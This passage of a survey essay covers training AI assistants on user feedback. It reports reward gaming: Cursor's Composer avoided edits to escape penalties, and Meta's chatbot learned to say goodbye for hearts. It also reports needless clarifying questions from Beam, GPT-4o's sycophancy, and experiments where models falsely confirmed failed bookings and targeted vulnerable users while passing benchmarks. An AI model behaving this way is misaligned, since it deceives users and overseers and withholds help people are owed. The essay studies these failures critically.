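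Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had combined such descriptions with users' corrections in September 2025. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, summarises each user's past conversations as a written "persona", which might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. It then learns in two ways:

- **User-guided rewrites.** When a user retries a request with some feedback, as in about a quarter of the messages in WildChat, the model rewrites its earlier answer with the feedback in view. Training teaches it to prefer the rewrite to the original.
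- **Persona-based rewards.** For requests that drew no feedback, the model writes 64 candidate answers. A reward model scores them with the persona in view, and training teaches the model to prefer the best to the worst.

A rewrite is easier to inspect than a list of log-ratios, but it can change more than the user asked for. Li and colleagues point out that a model correcting a fact may also alter the style or organisation, and training then reinforces those changes too.

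Jin and colleagues tested the approach on later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model simulated each user and compared new answers with ChatGPT's originals. The untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training raised this to 52.0% with user-guided rewrites and 51.3% with persona-based rewards. Ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the untrained one, in 73% and 74% of cases.

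Users' feedback accounts for only part of this improvement. Training the model on new answers it produced without access to the feedback gave a win rate of 46.3% and achieved about 70% of the gain from rewrites. A reward model that ignored personas brought the score to 47.9%. Information about users made more difference to how well answers fitted the individual, with persona-based rewards scoring 61.0% and rewards that ignored the persona scoring 52.7%.

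Most of the gain also depended on discarding data. Real conversations contain harmful requests and feedback that contradicts what the user said earlier, so Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter out poor examples, including any rewrite that scored below the original answer. The model improved by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 without it. Filtering is sensible, but it means that users' corrections are used in training only if a reward model built beforehand scores them highly enough.

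### Learning from finished work

Users also correct a system by changing what it produced. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model on such changes at Tencent Cloud. Suppose a programmer is writing a function that calculates an average, and the model suggests dividing the total by the count. The programmer adds a line to handle an empty list and moves on. Echo finds the code before and after the gap the model tried to fill, waits until the programmer leaves that part of the file, and treats the code now in the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this answer to a length a programmer could check at a glance. Filters remove errors, passwords and malicious code, and the completion model then learns to produce the result directly.

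Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, whose code was not in the training data, the rate was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the Echo model, so the improvement was not limited to Tencent's staff. But Dong and colleagues also kept changing the filters and the mix of data during this period, so the rise isn't due to users' edits alone.

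Acceptance also depends on when the model makes a suggestion. Echo trains the model to stay silent in some situations, and a model that offers only safe suggestions would have a higher acceptance rate. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so some of the increase in acceptance may have come from fewer or shorter suggestions.

A programmer's final version of the code is better evidence than a complaint because the programmer has to use it, but Dong and colleagues note that this version may be a temporary workaround. They also limit their claims to tasks whose results people can check, since essays and advice have no single correct version.

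Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its model Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report tests that gave users either an old or a new version. The new version's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and its users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The same training also taught Composer to avoid penalties by not writing code, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and it made fewer and fewer edits until the company changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model is trained with real users than on a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. In this case, however, the company noticed the problem by monitoring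 how often the model edited code, and a polite question may not annoy users enough to make them complain.

### Simulated users and needless questions

Training on real users is slow and raises privacy problems, so many researchers simulate users with language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this approach to test whether self-distillation could adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers, and Qwen3-4B learned from the simulated user's replies. The trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. In another test, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted.

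These tests show that the mechanism can quickly pick up a clear, consistent preference, but they provide much less evidence about how it would work with real people. The researchers told the simulated user to comment only on the preferences in its profile, so every reply was relevant. The model that wrote the replies also judged the results, and it was instructed to ignore whether answers were factually correct.

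Li and colleagues compared feedback from simulated and real users, using a language model to check whether a user's first feedback on a task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task hardly narrowed the gap. A method that works with simulated users may therefore learn much more slowly from real ones.

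Training with simulated users can also give a model habits that real users don't want. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case with Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection trained Beam on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks with a simulated user who didn't always give all the necessary information at the start, so in some tasks the model had to ask follow-up questions to succeed. It then began asking questions in ordinary conversations too, even when the user had already given enough information.

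Reflection dealt with this by adding two automatic graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other penalised holding back, such as asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason. The company weighted each penalty according to how accurately its grader matched human labels. Together, the penalties reduced the needless questions.

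The graders worked because people had supplied a standard from outside the simulation. Every two weeks, Reflection collects new human labels on answers from its latest models, much as Anthropic retrained on fresh comparisons in 2022. Five people label each pair of answers. At first they cared most about whether an answer covered everything, but as the model improved they gave more weight to whether it stayed on topic. A reward model fixed at the start would have kept rewarding longer coverage after people stopped wanting it.

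### Following instructions and holding good values

The benchmarks in this research almost exclusively measure how well a model does what the user asked, rather than whether it has better values. Better values would show mainly where doing what the user asked isn't enough, such as when a request would hurt someone else or when the truth is unwelcome. IFEval counts instructions obeyed, and AlpacaEval measures which answer to a general request a judge prefers. Jin and colleagues' tests also measure how well an answer suits the individual user, and Echo's acceptance rate measures whether a programmer found a suggestion useful.

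One of the simulated users in the personalisation tests objected to sycophancy, but that user's profile defines it as filler such as "Good question" at the start of an answer. A model could drop the compliment and still agree with everything the user says, so the tests don't measure a change in values. Kleine Buening and colleagues ran one test closer to a value, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after.

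A model can become more helpful while its other values get worse. In Bai and colleagues' study, reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two answers. Policies trained only to be helpful were also far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Training on both kinds of judgement largely solved the problem. But the judgements about harm came from crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to look for it, and users who want a harmful answer have no reason to provide such judgements.

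Suppose a user asks for a fake invoice, the model refuses, and the user replies, "Just write it." If the model would still refuse after seeing that reply, the log-ratios stay near zero and self-distillation leaves the refusal intact. If the reply makes refusing even slightly less likely, training weakens the refusal, and the effect could add up over many such replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish good feedback from an attempt to corrupt the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt in which the model reconsiders its answer, to guide how it interprets the reply.

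Reflection instead ranks its principles. Beam's safety rules come first, and no message from a user or developer may override them. Accuracy and following instructions come second, and helpfulness, which includes style and thoroughness, comes third. Users' preferences can therefore shape how Beam answers an ordinary request, but the company decides in advance which requests Beam should refuse.

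## Deployed assistants: how users correct them and how user approval misled training

Methods that train on users' replies can learn only from users who reply. Nobody asks people to correct the assistant they use at work or at home, and many would rather spend their time on something else.

### What users do when an answer goes wrong

For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, 12 researchers in fields from engineering to the humanities kept diaries of unsatisfactory exchanges with language models they used as research assistants. They noted what they asked for, what the model produced, how they responded and how the exchange ended. They then discussed the entries in four workshops of about three hours each.

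Most entries described a failed task or conversation. One participant asked for publications on antislavery movements and received mostly American material. Another asked ChatGPT to fix code, and it called its fixes "bulletproof" although they didn't work. A third asked for advice on handling distress in a mental health study. The model replied that the study wouldn't reflect lived experience unless it involved people in crisis.

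Participants named the values at stake, such as research integrity and care for people, only later, in the workshops. This fits the argument that people recognise a bad answer more easily than they can state the standard it violates. But the organisers told participants to look for a value behind each entry, and many struggled to make the connection, so the exercise may have produced some of the values it recorded.

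Participants who tried to repair an exchange mostly reworded the request or added examples, and those with more technical experience were more willing to keep trying. One participant had no interest in learning tricks for writing prompts. Several workshop groups also defended withdrawing from the model as a legitimate response to a conflict of values, and one participant proposed a daily limit on use. Users who withdraw have judged the assistant, but they give developers no correction to train on.

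Leaving is harder for people who treat an assistant as a friend or partner. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied users of AI companions, which are chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI that play a character, often over months of conversation. They collected 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to put a stop to such remarks. These users described seven strategies, which fall into three groups:

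| Group | What users did | How well they thought it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Rewound the conversation or rewrote a reply; gave low ratings | Often only briefly, and a single low rating did little |
| Argumentative | Reasoned with the companion; coaxed it gently; got angry | Longer, if they were patient, but at an emotional cost |
| Character | Changed the character's description; stepped out of the role-play to object | Quick apologies, but the remarks could return |

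One user argued with an AI companion for several hours, failed to change it and ended up exhausted. Another was reluctant to rewind a conversation because doing so would erase months of shared memories.

Fan and colleagues recorded users' views of how well the strategies worked in the short term, but did not test the companions themselves. One user said that gentle conversation had made a companion kinder, but that it would still make discriminatory remarks to a new account. The correction had changed how the companion treated that user, but not the underlying model. Another user was pleased that companions argued at first and then gradually yielded until they agreed completely. This could mean that the companions had learned something, or that they give in to anyone who keeps arguing.

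### Who corrects and who stays silent

In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for corrections in about 16,000 sessions with AI agents that use tools, for example to edit files or run commands. About three quarters of the sessions contained more than one user message, and the user signalled an error in 38.7% of those sessions.

That figure comes from matching keywords. A session counted if any message after the first contained an expression such as "wrong", "error", "fix" or "try again". "Now fix the footnotes" would count as a correction, but "no, the other file" would not. The analysis also lists corrections in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, which its own definition should rule out.

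Long sessions also give users many chances to type one of the listed expressions. The median multi-turn session had ten user messages. If each of the nine follow-ups independently had a 5% chance of containing a listed expression, about 37% of such sessions (1 − 0.95⁹) would contain at least one. The result could therefore hold even if corrections made up a small share of messages.

Half of the sessions came from a company's internal assistant, whose users had agreed to share their logs, and the rest from two public datasets. People who work with such agents can often see immediately that a command has failed, and 36% of the corrections followed a step in which the agent used a tool. The 38.7% is far above the roughly 3% of ChatGPT conversations selected for WildFeedback, but the two figures are based on different definitions and kinds of work, so neither shows how often users correct AI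 in general.

Feedback buttons capture even less. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one as they say goodbye. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mainly from those exchanges.

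People who do give feedback also differ in what they notice. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, asked 57 people to judge answers that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Ratings varied with native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with annotation. However, only eight participants had no experience of AI and only six had annotated data before, so the last two comparisons depend on very few people.

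Small studies such as the diaries and interviews can show that a problem exists and how people make sense of it, but not how common it is. Fan and colleagues found misogyny in 48 of their 77 posts, but they had searched for complaints about discrimination and picked posts that described it clearly. They then recruited interviewees from the people who had complained. Users who ignored the problem or deleted the app without complaining had little chance of appearing in the study, and a developer can't tell them from satisfied users who also say nothing.

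### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when it was inaccurate or against their interests. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

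OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

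A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Moving ten percentage points of weight to users' ratings narrows its lead to 7.1 against 6.9. A second shift of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 7.2 to 6.8, even though either shift alone would have passed a test because the honest answer would still have won.

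OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the weights nor the results of removing one change at a time, so users' ratings are a likely cause, but the size of their effect is unknown. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial was likely to favour the same behaviour that the new reward encouraged.

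Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even where the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these plans within days of the failure, and its two statements contain no evidence of how well they worked.

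User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI spent the weekend after the release monitoring early use and internal signals, including user reports. Users' ratings had probably encouraged the flattery, but users helped to expose it once they could describe the problem in their own words.

### How training on approval can produce manipulation

An experiment published some months before the update had shown how much worse the problem could get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied feedback gaming, in which a system earns good feedback by influencing the person who gives it instead of serving them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, simulated users approved or disapproved of the model's answers. Training then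 made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round used the retrained model.

The simulated users, played by other language models, appeared in four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approves of encouragement. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
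- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later answers more highly.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, and similar training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they made only some of the users vulnerable. Short descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other users implied that they could make their own decisions.

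When just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group and behaved well with everyone else. The arithmetic of the reward explains why a small share was enough. The average approval that training tries to raise is

$$0.98\, r_{\text{others}} + 0.02\, r_{\text{vulnerable}}$$

where each *r* is the average approval from that group. Because the model can read the descriptions, it can treat the groups differently and raise the second term without lowering the first. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but the answer that earns most approval from its members stays the same. If approval among vulnerable users rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the overall average would rise by only 0.014. The model also targeted vulnerable users when the descriptions did not call them gullible, as long as something in the text distinguished them.

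Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which used a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the obviously bad conversations, but the trained model could still learn to misbehave consistently from the borderline ones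 that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a model of this kind, since its benchmark scores were no different from the original model's when 2% of users were vulnerable. Reading a model's reasoning was also inconclusive. When the researchers let a model write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and such text may not reflect what actually produces an answer. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was so widespread, but a model that misled only 2% of users could go undetected for much longer.

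The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them approve of harm. The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what happens when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how many people give it. In the main experiments, approval was also the only reward, whereas OpenAI used several reward signals.

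### Sycophancy in 2025 and 2026

Sycophancy didn't disappear with the rollback, though its extent depends on what researchers count. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures:

- **Giving way on facts.** The model drops a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects.
- **Echoing opinions.** The model agrees with a view the user has expressed.
- **Protecting the user's self-image.** The model goes too far in sparing the user embarrassment or criticism.

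*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with and without instructions about how to treat users. Without them, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. The figure fell to 54.8% with one set of instructions, which told the model to put accuracy before agreement, point out faulty reasoning and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. In another test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for an alternative, often incorrect answer, the same instructions raised the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9%. These results come from one small model and may not hold for the largest current ones, but they show that a developer's instructions can considerably reduce undue agreement with users.

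The second test also exposes a difficulty for any system that learns from correction. Such a system should give way when the user is right, but giving way when the user is wrong is sycophancy. The model can safely defer on matters of taste, but it needs some standard besides the user's displeasure to judge corrections on matters of fact.

Sycophancy scores need careful interpretation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark that varies the timing and forcefulness of the user's objection together, so its scores can't separate the effects of the two. The paper also cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially if the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and notes that researchers rarely check automated judges against human perceptions of sycophancy.

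*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about things like investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. The researchers then sent standard opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot, and newer models were no worse than older ones.

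Despite its bias, the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them further apart. Its slanted advice still contained facts and objections that participants hadn't considered. These were economic decisions, so the result may not extend to someone in a personal crisis or in love with an AI companion.

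### Combining approval with other evidence

People who want to keep learning from users can reply that OpenAI simply gave user approval too much weight. As OpenAI itself observes, a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. On this view, approval remains informative if developers balance it with other signals, or collect it after users know how things turned out.

Han and colleagues tested the first half of this reply on Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Three versions of a Llama 3 model differed only in how much weight the heart reward had. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

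| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Some of the gain came from the model learning to say goodbye, since users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

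The other rewards made the gaming milder but did not remove the incentive for it. With the lower weight, Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness. But "bye" still became almost three times as common, and the safety score fell about as much as with the higher weight. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

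Approval worked much better as a measurement than as a training target. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A developer could so use the score to spot a version that people would dislike before releasing it. But once a model is trained to raise the score, a high score may show only that the model has learned a better trick for earning it.

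*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training conversational models for a live product, reaches a similar conclusion. Its developers found that predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up broadly agreed with their main reward model. However, users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, or gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat during an exchange of pleasantries. The developers therefore used the predictions as additional scores when ranking sampled answers, rather than training on them directly. This still favours answers that please people, but it puts less pressure on the model to find new ways of pleasing them.

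Waiting for a later judgement would help in some of Williams and colleagues' settings. The traveller with no ticket will find out at the airport at the latest. In the advice setting, however, the later judgement taught the model to encourage harmful behaviour, because the simulated user tried it, enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly. A delay protects people only if the harm becomes apparent in that time and the assistant hasn't changed the values they judge it by.

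Long-term signals are also hard to use. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts among a new user's ratings was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who like the chatbot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Returning is also a poor measure of benefit, because someone who has become dependent on a companion returns every day. Han and colleagues warn that signals as distant as retention are much harder to predict from individual answers, and left training on them for future work.

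Two of the 2026 experiments suggest that developers who simply followed users' approval might avoid adding more flattery but keep what is already there. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate the chatbot after each decision. They rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or improve an email with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The two sycophantic versions earned no better ratings than the default, but participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

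Naveed and Fain also compared users' approval with the quality of the finished emails. An automated grader that didn't know which version had helped found no significant difference in quality. The version people liked least had helped them about as well as the others, which ratings alone would not have shown. Developers can make the same kind of check when they can test whether code runs or a booking exists. For a conversation with an AI companion, they may have little to go on besides how the user feels about it.

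## Experiments in which groups agree on rules for an AI system

A developer can learn from users' ratings what individuals liked, but not which rules people would accept for a system they all share. A public consultation can identify such rules, but it is often slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States rewrote the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. The old algorithm used how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics objected that this was unfair to older people and overlooked medical urgency. Patients, experts and advocates debated the trade-offs over many rounds and arrived at an algorithm that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

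Several research teams have tried to speed up agreement by collecting views online and using software to find what people have in common.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. They tested it on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and not on rules for AI, but the same procedure could be used to decide how an assistant should behave.

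1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes writing a private opinion.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election where every member counts equally. Its voting rule stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
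5. The members rank the most successful candidates themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system writes and selects revised statements, the members vote again, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly members endorsed the result.

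The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training, plus a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

The mediators were not professionals and had no critique round, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a skilled mediator who could redraft after hearing objections. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

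The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements that used those critiques with statements from a version of the machine that wasn't given them. People still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

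### Persuasion or giving way

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

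When 372 other participants rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't change, so reading other people's views was not enough to bring opinions closer together. But the mediator may not need to be an AI, since opinions converged to a similar degree in groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's.

People's views shifted, on balance, towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The wording of the statements, however, shifted towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a scale between the two positions. They found that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised statements.

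Some evidence suggests that people were persuaded. Members wrote in private and didn't talk to each other, which removes much of the usual pressure to conform. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements also didn't move further towards the majority. However, the researchers took the final ratings immediately after the discussions, so they couldn't tell whether the new views lasted. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of discussions, although in two thirds of them they thought the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own opinion did.

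Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement without sharing a single view. A statement can describe a range of opinions, and people may accept it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement". That is a reasonable aim for a political discussion, but it is less useful for a developer, because an accurate account of why people disagree about what an assistant should do doesn't give the assistant a rule to follow.

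Other critics object to making agreement the target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around consensus, so a system built to maximise endorsement may work against people's freedom to argue. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* maintains that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation loses body language and the chance to get to know the other side.

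They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit didn't move. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony. The machine doesn't check facts either, so if the members of a group are badly informed, the statement it writes for them may be too.

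### A constitution written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) applied public agreement directly to a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults and asked them what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

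Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They later cut the total to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups and gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

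$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula takes the estimated probability that a random member of each group *g* agrees with the statement, and multiplies these probabilities together. The result can differ from an ordinary vote. Suppose two groups of equal size consider two statements:

| Statement | Support in group 1 | Support in group 2 | Average | Product |
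|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 0.19 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher product because multiplication heavily penalises a statement that one group rejects. If group 1 had twice as many members, A's overall support would rise to 70% but the products would stay the same, so a large group can't impose a rule just by having more members.

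The same feature lets one group block a rule that another group needs. If statement A required the assistant to accommodate a disability common in group 1, indifference in group 2 would be enough to block it. The formula also doesn't protect minorities scattered across both groups. If 5% of each group objected to a statement that everyone else supported, it would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support answers this objection for the opinion groups that the software detects, but not for smaller minorities inside them.

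Tessler and colleagues argued in 2026 that an explicit voting rule at least lets designers decide openly how much weight to give minorities. An earlier version of their system could count everyone equally or consider only the least satisfied person. If each option were judged by the support it gets from its less supportive group, B would beat A by 55% to 20%. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores of how strongly people feel, partly because people can exaggerate their scores to gain influence.

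Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic then used for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so at least 72% of each group supported every chosen statement, or about 85% if both groups supported it equally. A and B would both have scored well below this. The threshold therefore partly explains the high level of agreement in the public constitution, but there was also little disagreement to begin with, since the median score across all 275 statements was 0.70.

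Scoring statements one at a time does not show whether the whole set is balanced. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the method offers no formal guarantees. It suggests treating the choice as an election with many winners, with values as the candidates and the constitution as the elected committee. Researchers could then use voting theory to check whether a sizeable group had received a fair share of the seats.

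### How the public's model differed

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, settings and number of training steps, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

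About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

In tests, the two models were equally good at maths and general knowledge. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. Raters found the models about equally helpful but judged the company's slightly more harmless, by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means they would prefer the company's model about 53% of the time. This difference was only just statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equally harmless.

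The models also differed on disputed subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less closely across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to take a side. People apparently wanted an impartial assistant more than one that shared their opinions. A developer could not have learned this by training a model to imitate those opinions.

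These differences fit the two constitutions, but they don't show how faithfully either model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so the public agreed on a list of rules without deciding which should take priority when two clash.

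### Vague agreement and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that voting to find statements with broad support favours vague ones. Their examples from the public constitution process include "The AI should always do the right thing". People can agree on a statement like this because it commits them to very little, and two people who vote for it may want opposite answers to the same request.

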